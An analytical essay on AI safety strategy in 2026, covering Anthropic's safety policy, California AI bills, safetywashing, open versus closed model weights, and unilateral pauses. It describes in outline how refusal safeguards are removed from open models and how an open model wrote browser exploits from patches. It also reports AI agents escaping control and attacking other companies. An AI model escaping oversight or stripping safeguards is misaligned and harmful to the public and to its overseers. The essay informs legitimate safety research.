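Critics complain that people relied on the promise. One says Anthropic employees told them more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Another thinks people made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky guesses there is some truth in this but is surprised by how few specific examples he has seen. He also admits that people could easily get the impression that the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

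The critics were right on the narrow point that the RSP was not a commitment. A company that can rewrite its promise will be most tempted to do so when keeping it becomes burdensome, and that is roughly what happened. Some defenders have moved towards this view. One wrote in the LessWrong thread that a critic's perspective on RSPs had "aged better than mine". Another said the plan had always depended on governments turning the policies into law, and that this was now very unlikely.

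Karnofsky had hoped for much more political will to slow AI, but he thinks the shortfall hurts advocates of an immediate pause even more, since their plan needed more of it. That reply was strong in February 2026. It is weaker now that Congress has a bill to ban superintelligence and Anthropic's chief executive wants the law to limit the pace of development.

The new policy replaces promises with public reports and goals. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a report on the risks from its models, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. One was to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. The method had to work at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such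 holes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as complete in October 2026, almost three months early. So goals without penalties can still get results, at least when the goal is a technical project the company would want to finish anyway.

The new policy also retains thresholds, including one for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in August 2026, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). In November it told investors that it had met the doubling threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day earlier Anthropic had said its newest model did not meet it. The statements can both be true, since the one to investors was about the company's overall progress and the earlier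 one was about a single model. But they show how much judgement is still involved in applying a threshold that sounds clear-cut.

### Two Californian bills

If voluntary promises are this fragile, the inside strategy needs laws. Its record there is mixed, and California provides the clearest example.

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued developers who failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic said in July that it would support the bill only with changes. It wanted the state to punish companies whose carelessness led to disaster, instead of enforcing rules before any harm occurred, and it objected to a proposed new regulator.

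Wiener made many of these changes. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter urging Newsom to approve the bill. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, requires less. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

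SB 53 strengthens the case for RSPs because it turns a voluntary practice into a legal duty. Anthropic says its policy was meant to encourage this kind of transparency law, and cites similar rules in New York and the European Union. But SB 53 mostly requires Anthropic to do what it was already doing. SB 1047 might have required more of the company, and Anthropic sent a lukewarm letter about that bill only after Wiener had weakened it.

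Amodei now wants stricter regulation than SB 1047 would have imposed. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), he has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and for blocking the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without better safety and security. These measures would allow enforcement before harm occurs, which Anthropic asked Wiener to remove from the bill in 2024. Amodei would presumably say that the models have changed since then, and they have. Critics of Anthropic's 2024 letter can reasonably reply that a law takes years to pass and implement, so the work needed to start before the models changed.

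### Whether insiders moved their employers in 2026

The July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), looks like the best evidence that employees can change what their companies do, although it asks only for the tools to slow down, not for a slowdown. An article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), contrasts it with the 2023 call for a pause, which came from people outside the leading companies. Researchers at those companies signed the new petition, and the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it almost at once.

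That speed is a reason to doubt that employees persuaded their managers, who had already agreed. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI helped shape the petition's language. Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a pause in June, a month before the petition, and its chief executive signed it.

Meta is a better test because it was not already leaning towards the petition. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment and risk both signed, but on the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued publicly that preaching AI doom and centralising regulation was the more dangerous course. The petition did not win over Meta, though it quickly gained support from two companies that were already leaning its way.

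The statement may still have had a less visible benefit. Each company says it can't slow down because the others won't, so it is useful for them all to learn publicly how many of their rivals' senior people want a way to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate.

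Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. He had become convinced that preventing risks was no longer enough, and that companies must also improve their models more slowly. He proposed that every frontier company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

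Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators get "employee-like access" to training methods as well as finished models, much as some bank supervisors work alongside the bank's own staff. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators can publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. They had begun work by late November.

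Amodei says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had escaped in July and attacked other companies. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He doesn't mention pressure from his staff. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned in protest four days before the essay appeared, but a company would struggle to design a programme of permanent outside evaluators in that time. The episode is therefore clearer evidence of what a worried chief executive can do than of what a worried employee can do.

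On 30 November Amodei went further and delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that training would start in January at the earliest. Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. In the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

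Anthropic's delay of its next model at least shows that a leading company can slow down a little without waiting for its rivals. But it seems to have done the company little harm. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. We still know little about what the company would do if caution meant losing the lead.

### Financial interest

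Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, the largest such sale on record. Dario Amodei is a billionaire, and Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. One commenter on the new RSP was astonished that people could write about the change at such length without mentioning conflicts of interest like these.

Karpf makes a related point about the September essay. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, he runs the leading company, and a general slowdown tends to benefit whoever is ahead. Karpf doesn't think the industry should police itself.

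One reply is that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. This makes simple greed an unlikely motive. But it doesn't address the subtler worry that people who have spent six years building something, even those who own no shares, find it hard to conclude that it should not exist.

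A second reply is that an argument can be right whoever benefits from it. Outside evaluators, for example, are a good idea even if they suit Anthropic. The conflict of interest matters most where outsiders must rely on the company's judgement, and they must do so more under the revised Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) than under the original.

### What employees can say

Insiders have information the public lacks, but they can't always share it. AI companies, like most large firms, control who talks to journalists and goes on podcasts. Until May 2024, OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it.

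Critics think the milder restrictions do harm too. A researcher who spends two hours on a podcast cheerfully explaining alignment methods, and never mentions that they would prefer everyone to stop, gives listeners the impression that the experts have the problem under control. Some company researchers accept that this does harm but think it is justified. They argue that senior managers would be less willing to listen to safety staff who had a reputation for causing trouble in the press, and that the whole strategy depends on managers listening. They add that you can learn little from a company's press office about how its engineers make decisions.

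By late 2026 some insiders were speaking openly about the risks of AI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Both are senior and hard to replace, though, so a junior researcher may not feel as free to speak.

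### Safetywashing

Safetywashing means presenting something as safety progress when it mainly improves a company's products or reputation. The word comes from "greenwashing", and people use it for two different complaints.

The technical complaint is that much safety research is ordinary product development under another name. In 2024, researchers led by the Center for AI Safety compared models' scores on popular safety tests with their general ability. On many of the tests, more capable models scored better, so a company could report progress on safety just by building a bigger model. Other tests, including some for bias and for flattering the user, did not follow this pattern, so the complaint is fair about only some safety research.

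The political complaint is that safety teams make a reckless industry look responsible. Officials can't easily tell which researchers work on catastrophic risk and which work on making a chatbot follow instructions, since companies call both "alignment". Insiders sometimes argue that, because of this confusion, officials would hardly notice if the worried researchers all left, since the company could point to the people who remained. That may be true, but insiders who argue this also concede that officials can learn very little from the "alignment" label.

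Lobbying is more revealing than job titles. Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, told followers that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying their lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Those efforts are difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's support for pacing.

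Anthropic's embedded evaluators are harder to dismiss as safetywashing because they can publish things the company doesn't want published. But Anthropic could withdraw their access, as it withdrew its promise to pause, unless a law requires it to let them stay.

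## Open weights or closed release

Anthropic's outside evaluators can study its models only because Anthropic lets them. Publishing a model's weights gives outsiders access that no company can take back, but it gives criminals the same access. Safety advocates disagree about whether the benefit outweighs the risk, though more quietly than they disagree about working at Anthropic. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that most AI safety organisations had stayed neutral and that he knew of none that made opposing open weights a centrepiece of its activism.

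### What publishing the weights changes

When a company keeps a model's weights private, every question a user asks goes to the company's computers. The company can refuse to answer, look for suspicious patterns, ban the user, and correct a fault for everyone at once. An open model can run on the user's own machine, where its developer can do none of these things. Publication is also permanent, because a developer can take the file off its website but not off the computers of people who have downloaded it. Those people could keep running their copies even if a treaty halted all training.

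Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can continue the training. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on new examples, can teach it to obey requests it used to refuse. Researchers have also traced refusal to a single direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Someone with the weights can switch refusal off by cancelling that direction. Thinking Machines publishes the weights of its own models, yet its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* warns developers not to count on refusal as "a durable safeguard".

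Some open models hardly refuse anything to begin with. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Publishing weights also lets anyone examine a model's internals. Researchers learned how shallow refusal is by studying open weights, and their findings help both people who want to strengthen safeguards and people who want to remove them. But outsiders usually still can't see what a model was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the training data details that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

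### The safety case for openness

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, began in 2020 with volunteers who wanted to reproduce GPT-3, which OpenAI had kept private. A year later one of its founders, Connor Leahy, explained why the group gave its models away. PulseAugur's *Why Release a Large Language Model?* summarises his argument that important safety research, especially on what happens inside a model, needs access to large models. He thought the models of the day would not end the world, so it was better to study them before more dangerous ones arrived. He also thought withholding them was futile, because anyone with enough money could build their own.

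The argument about research has held up well, as the work on refusal shows. The argument about danger was true only of weak models. Leahy has since become a prominent campaigner against building superintelligence, which is consistent with what he wrote. The argument from futility is harder to judge. Far fewer organisations can afford to train a frontier model now than could afford to copy GPT-3, but only one of them has to publish its weights to make withholding by the others futile.

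EleutherAI still favours openness. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, its executive director, Biderman, told a US Senate forum that secrecy and privatisation would put both American leadership and AI safety at risk. EleutherAI also signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the July 2026 letter that Nvidia's chief executive promoted. The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. But it argues that closed models are not safe by default, because they can be stolen and can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.

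Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more worried about power. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) objects mainly to Plan C, Alexander's name for the fallback in which careful companies keep a lead and use it to do safety research, but he also explains why he sympathizes with companies that publish weights, in China and elsewhere. He describes two reactions to AI and calls both natural. People who expect something as big as the industrial revolution want all of humanity to share it, rather than let a few people in one country decide who counts as a second-class citizen. People who think superintelligence could destroy the world within three years are appalled that anyone is still building it. Buterin claims only medium confidence in his conclusions.

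EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that Buterin thinks public weights would shrink the advantage of the closed companies and give more people tools to defend themselves. Without public weights, in his view, whole countries could depend on a handful of firms. He notes that the companies' plans for sharing the wealth from AI mostly cover people in their own countries, and that nobody abroad could enforce those plans.

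This is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to one company, but a weaker argument that open weights would prevent that. Someone who downloads a model can use it but can't train its successor, which takes far more computing power, so the companies with the chips keep most of their advantage. Buterin also doesn't seem to think publishing weights solves everything. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes his idea for a "transparent sandbox", which would split a model's weights physically between countries so that no organisation held them all. That would spread power by making sure nobody had a full copy, which is nearly the opposite of publishing the weights.

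Supporters of openness also say that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Anthropic lets selected organisations use its best hacking model to find flaws in their own software, but a small hospital or a volunteer programmer is unlikely to get an invitation. Defenders may also need to alter a model, as the winners of a US government contest did when they fine-tuned one to find and repair software vulnerabilities.

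Both sides have money at stake. Many of the letter's signatories sell the chips or cloud services that people use to run open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed companies stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. The article describes both companies warning Washington about powerful open models. OpenAI also signed the letter, which is dated two days after the article appeared.

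### The safety case for keeping weights private

In 2023 Meta was publishing increasingly capable models, and much of the AI industry assumed that openness would benefit AI as it had benefited software. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that some models expected in the near future might be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They looked for other ways to provide the benefits people hoped to gain from openness, such as outside scrutiny, including by giving researchers special access.

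Flaws in a model are harder to fix than bugs in open-source software, which weakens the comparison between the two. When someone finds a bug in an open-source program, the maintainers can fix it and most users will install the update. But a criminal who can exploit a flaw in a model will keep the old version.

Amodei made the current version of the case in July 2026, in a statement on open weights that Anthropic published after the industry letter. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denied that Anthropic had ever wanted a ban. But he rejected the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, for example, he said a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years, even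 with an effort like the one that produced the COVID-19 vaccines.

Alexander found Anthropic's position ambiguous. He wrote that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year, and that the statement didn't say what should happen then. Amodei did propose compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. But if a model fails because its safeguards can be removed, a closed developer can add more monitoring and try again, while an open developer may have no option except to withhold the model.

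Open weights also make alignment less secure. If a company learned to make a model safe, anyone could retrain the published copy to be unsafe. Alexander is fairly relaxed about this because nobody can align AI yet. He also thinks that if the closed companies managed it, they would have about six months to warn people before an open model caught up.

Advocates who agree on all these facts can still disagree about what to do, depending on which catastrophe worries them most. Someone who mainly fears an engineered pandemic has good reason to keep private the weights of a model with virology capabilities, while someone more worried that a future AI will escape human control might accept some misuse now in return for more outside research on alignment.

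### Counting only the added harm

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond the harm people could already do with closed models or older technology. A long list of crimes that people could commit with an open model doesn't show that publishing it is dangerous, because they might commit the same crimes without it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out the six steps of the marginal risk framework.

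A recent experiment makes a good test case. Firefox is an open-source browser, so anyone can read its security fixes, sometimes before the updated version reaches users. Programmers call the delay the patch gap. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave these unshipped fixes to GLM-5.3, an open model that Z.ai released in August 2026. It worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and wrote working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to be able to read the files on their computer. The framework would treat the case like this:

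1. Specify the threat. A criminal with little hacking skill uses GLM-5.3 to steal passwords from Firefox users who haven't yet received the latest fix.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. Skilled hackers already knew about the patch gap, and an unskilled one could try to trick a closed model into helping. That looks difficult. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.
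3. Consider the existing defences. Firefox normally updates itself, which limits how long the attack works, and the criminal still has to get people to visit the page.
4. Look for evidence of added harm. Suppose a specialist would charge $50,000 to write the attack and the criminal expects to make $20,000 from it before the update arrives. The crime doesn't pay without the model, but at $1,000 it does. The experiment is good evidence that the attack has become cheap. It can't show how many criminals will bother.
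5. Ask how hard the added harm is to prevent. Mozilla could ship fixes sooner, or keep them out of public view until they are ready.
6. State the assumptions. This estimate assumes that the criminal can run a very large model and that no earlier open model would have done the job as cheaply.

By this analysis, GLM-5.3 adds a real risk for Firefox users, but Mozilla could greatly reduce that risk by changing how it publishes fixes. The same steps could give a much worse result for a virus, because step five would involve vaccinating the world.

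Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that the existing research was too thin to establish the marginal risk of open models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. People on both sides have since measured this risk more carefully, but the results still depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Developers tend to compare a new open model with the best open model already available. If ten successive releases each make some crime 5% easier than the last, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though the crime has become 63% easier overall. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on the day of release can't determine how much harm will follow, because people keep modifying the model afterwards.

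### Testing a model as a criminal would use it

Anyone can retrain an open model, so testing only the version that refuses harmful requests wouldn't show how dangerous it could become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make OpenAI's open model gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release in August 2025. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on contests in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

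The malicious versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" level of danger in both fields. They may have been slightly better at biology than other open models, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests at least one other open model already scored about as well. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to publish.

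This was a serious attempt to estimate the worst case, and OpenAI probably trains models better than most criminals do. But the estimate covers only training methods that existed in August 2025, and people who downloaded gpt-oss can keep it indefinitely and apply methods invented later.

Thinking Machines ran a similar test on its Inkling models in 2026. It trained versions that complied with harmful requests and brought in four outside organisations to look for problems ranging from weapons knowledge to sabotage. None of this testing revealed a material risk beyond what existing open models already posed. The company acknowledges that Inkling is not at the frontier and expects the balance to change as its models improve.

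### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

A more ambitious idea is to build a model that never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They flagged documents containing suspicious terms and used a small AI classifier to decide which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects, but much worse on questions about biological threats.

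The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words), more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods, which added safeguards after the main training.

These earlier methods had discouraging results. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues simulated attacks during training and adjusted the weights so that the attacks would fail. The safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, but later that year other researchers found that small changes to the attack could defeat them.

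Filtering also has a serious limit, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search engine. Thinking Machines also worries that a model that reasons well enough could work out what the filter removed. Experiments on a model of 6.9 billion parameters can't rule this out. Filtering seems more promising for biology, where much of the knowledge is specific laboratory findings, than for hacking, which is hard to separate from ordinary programming.

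Even a perfect filter would help only if developers used it. The strongest open models come from Chinese companies, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with safeguards that barely worked. EleutherAI helped develop the filtering, which shows that open research can contribute to safety, but nobody can make Z.ai adopt the filtering.

### How far open models lag behind

The best open models are a few months behind the best closed ones, though the gap depends on what researchers measure. Lee and Barry (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, measured hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. They found in October that GLM-5.3, the best open model on their index, scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

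*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index of general ability. On 3 December, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model is released, so it was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November.

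Other estimates mostly fall between these. Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability at four months for early 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported a gap of four to seven months on hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because some developers prepare their models for tests they can see. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, which would make the true gap longer.

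Both sides can draw support from a short gap between closed and open models. Supporters of open weights can argue that if criminals will be able to download an ability in six months anyway, closed release gives up the benefits of openness for a brief delay. Supporters of closed release can argue that it is the only protection anyone has, and that governments should widen the gap. Amodei wants to do this by keeping advanced chips out of China and stopping companies there from training their models on American models' answers at industrial scale.

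The disagreement is partly about what defenders can do in six months. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, its first model that could write sophisticated attacks by itself. The organisations that had access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3 followed in August. Those four months were evidently long enough to be useful, though a flaw that has been found still has to be repaired on everyone's computer. In biology, defenders might need more than a year.

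The effect of a ban also depends on whose weights a government can control. By Raschka's figures, the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. A ban that applied only to American developers would therefore do little to hinder criminals, who could use Chinese models, but it would deprive American researchers of models they could trust more.

### Between open and closed

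Thinking Machines recommends staged release, a middle option between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A few vetted defenders use the model first, through the developer's own service, and then the public does, under monitoring. Some users may also fine-tune the model on the developer's computers, which gives them much of the benefit of open weights while the developer can still cut them off. Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service of this kind. The developer publishes the weights only if the earlier stages suggest that this is safe.

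Staged release gives defenders time and preserves the option of stopping, but someone still has to decide when to move to the next stage. Thinking Machines admits that it hasn't settled what evidence should justify each step. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for widely accepted standards for these decisions, so that developers don't invent their own.

Others would set a capability threshold. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* bases the level of checking on how an open model compares with the most capable closed models, with outside audits and the most intensive testing for any that surpasses them. This is easy to apply but measures the wrong thing if those closed models are already dangerous. An open model could be six months behind them and still give instructions for making a virus. Amodei's compulsory tests would avoid this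 problem by checking for dangerous abilities directly, though he accepts that they would have to be global to work, which means the Chinese government would have to agree.

Alexander would mostly wait. He argues on Astral Codex Ten that governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly afterwards, so the first serious hack or small biological attack will probably bring a ban without help from safety advocates. He thinks they should save their political influence for preventing AI takeover, which may come without warning. He acknowledges that AI might improve so fast that no small biological attack comes before a large one.

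Another problem with waiting is that a ban can't recall open models that people have already downloaded. If a closed model helps someone kill two people with anthrax, its developer can block that use the same afternoon, but people with copies of an open model could keep using them, and the next person to try may be more competent. Alexander's plan works only if the models that cause the first small disasters are too weak to cause a large one.

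### What would change people's minds

The earliest evidence should come from hacking, because capable open models are already in circulation. Nathan Lambert, who advocates open models, wrote in the autumn of 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public sign that much had changed. A wave of critical software flaws that people called "Black October" then followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the claim but admitted he was nervous about it and unsure that "fine" was the right word.

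The events of October are poor evidence for either side, because security researchers found some of the worst flaws, including those in the programming language PHP, with closed models from OpenAI and Google. To show that open weights were doing serious harm, someone would have to trace a rise in successful attacks to models that criminals had downloaded, and show that closed models would have refused to help. Such evidence ought to sway Lambert, who thinks people can muddle through a period of disruption. If a year or two passes with models like GLM-5.3 freely available and hospitals and power grids still running, people who predicted disaster should become less confident in their predictions about hacking.

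In biology, advocates would have strong evidence for closed release if a trial showed that amateurs with a retrained open model did much better in a real laboratory than amateurs with a search engine. Evidence that filtering training data still works on frontier models, even when users give them search tools and scientific papers, would give worried advocates a good reason to accept the publication of more models' weights.

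None of these findings would resolve Buterin's worry about power. A trial showing that an open model could help someone make a virus might persuade him that nobody should publish the model, but he would still want to know who would control it if it were kept closed.

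## Would leaving or pausing alone slow the race?

On 31 October 2026, Scott Alexander started an argument about whether people who fear superintelligence should stop building it even if nobody else stops. Buterin joined in November because he distrusts companies that keep the best models private. Most participants want a global pause, but they disagree about what a worried researcher or company should do until there is one.

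### Plan A, Plan C and SURA

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) takes a set of lettered plans from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, and groups them into two. Plan A is to work for a global pause, which he hopes would last decades. People would use the time to solve alignment, make humans more intelligent, or entrench the pause so it could last indefinitely.

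Plan C is for a world where that fails and the race goes on. The companies that take alignment seriously, which Alexander calls "alignment-pilled", agree to pause together just before building superintelligence. The pause can last only as long as their lead over the next company. If two such companies are two months ahead, they have two months for alignment research before releasing a superintelligence that they hope is aligned. They pause this late so that they can do the research with the most advanced AIs possible. Alexander admits that this is dangerous, but he finds it hard to think of a better plan for that world.

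Alexander calls the view he opposes SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". As he defines it, its supporters think a careful company must stop even if it expects its rivals to continue. They think its worried employees should quit, including those who work on alignment and those who consider their employer better than its competitors. They also think a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI even if it expects, say, China to continue. He adds that they have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

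Probably few people hold all of this. PauseAI says it never wanted a unilateral pause. The Sanders and Casar bill comes close to the part about countries, since American companies would stop first. As for employees, Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) quotes a researcher who planned to decide not to take part, quit, and probably tell people, but had no idea what to do after that.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

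Until about 2023, Alexander writes, people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for Plan C. After ChatGPT drew the public's attention to AI, they put more effort into Plan A. He thinks they were right to do so but have now overcorrected. He says newcomers either don't know that anyone ever took Plan C seriously or suspect an accelerationist plot. He still prefers Plan A, but he objects to giving up much of the chance of carrying out Plan C for a tiny improvement, or none, in the odds of Plan A.

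His worry is easiest to see with employees. Plan C needs careful companies to be in the lead, to have good alignment teams, and to stop when the time comes. If everyone who worries about extinction leaves the most careful company, that company will have a weaker alignment team and fewer people who would insist on stopping.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker makes a similar argument about companies in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). He says safety measures are costly, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. He argues that if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also thinks AI has no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years, so he has less reason than most of the others to want a pause now. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work with AI, sponsored the post, though Decker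 says his views are independent.

The best open model is only about three months behind the best closed one, so a three-month pause by the companies with closed models would use up their lead if the followers kept up their pace. But the followers might slow down. If Amodei is right that Chinese companies train on American models' answers, they would have less to copy once the American models stopped improving. Nobody knows how much of the followers' speed comes from copying.

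Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied on 2 November in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He thinks people need "a damn good reason" to keep building something that might kill everyone. He agrees with Alexander that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, and that many of the good outcomes would therefore come through Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. They disagree about whether stopping alone damages Plan C. Mowshowitz says an extreme version could, but he expects reasonable versions to help Plan C too, though he admits that even the direction of the effect is unclear.

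### How shared aims lead to opposite advice

A toy model with made-up numbers illustrates the disagreement. Let p be the chance of a global pause, a the chance of a good outcome with a pause, and c the chance of a good outcome without one. Suppose a proposed action, perhaps a mass resignation, would raise p by d but lower c by k.

The action shifts a probability of d from worlds without a pause to worlds with one, which is worth d(a − c). It also does harm of k in every world that still has no pause, and those worlds now have a probability of 1 − p − d. So the action helps if:

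d(a − c) > (1 − p − d)k

Suppose p is 0.2, a is 0.9 and d is 0.02. An optimist who thinks Plan C would work half the time (c = 0.5) should support the action only if k is below about 0.010. A pessimist who gives Plan C a one in ten chance (c = 0.1) should support it if k is below about 0.021. If k is 0.015, the pessimist should tell people to resign and the optimist should tell them to stay, even though both want the same outcome and agree about the action's effects.

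They differ even more in proportion. The optimist should be willing to give up at most about 2% of the chance of success without a pause, and the pessimist about 20%. With these numbers, worlds with no pause also account for nearly 70% of the optimist's total chance of a good outcome and about 30% of the pessimist's. It therefore makes sense for the optimist to be more protective of Plan C.

All of this assumes that k is positive, which Mowshowitz doubts. If resignations frighten the remaining managers into taking more care, k is negative, and the action helps both the optimist and the pessimist as long as it doesn't make a pause less likely. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks SURA does make a pause less likely, in which case d is negative too. So they disagree about the direction of both effects, and would still disagree about those even if they agreed on how hard alignment is.

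The model is also no use to someone who, like Bernard Williams's chemist, thinks it is simply wrong to help build such a thing. Mowshowitz takes this objection seriously, though he doesn't reason that way himself.

### A pause that can end

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, complained on 3 November that Alexander had argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) says Alexander admits this deep in his post. Irving defends a unilateral pause that includes a plan for what to do if nobody else pauses.

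In his version, a frontier company announces that it has stopped trying to make its models more capable. It might stop only its large training runs, or its small experiments as well. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. Later, it works with others to tighten the definition. Its researchers move to alignment or to products, so nobody has to lose their job. If the other companies don't pause, it resumes training.

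This makes k much smaller. Suppose a company is three months ahead and pauses for one. If nobody follows, it still has a two-month lead and has done an extra month of alignment research. Alexander could fairly say that the month would have been more valuable at the end, with better AIs to help, but that loss is modest and much smaller than the loss from dropping out of the race.

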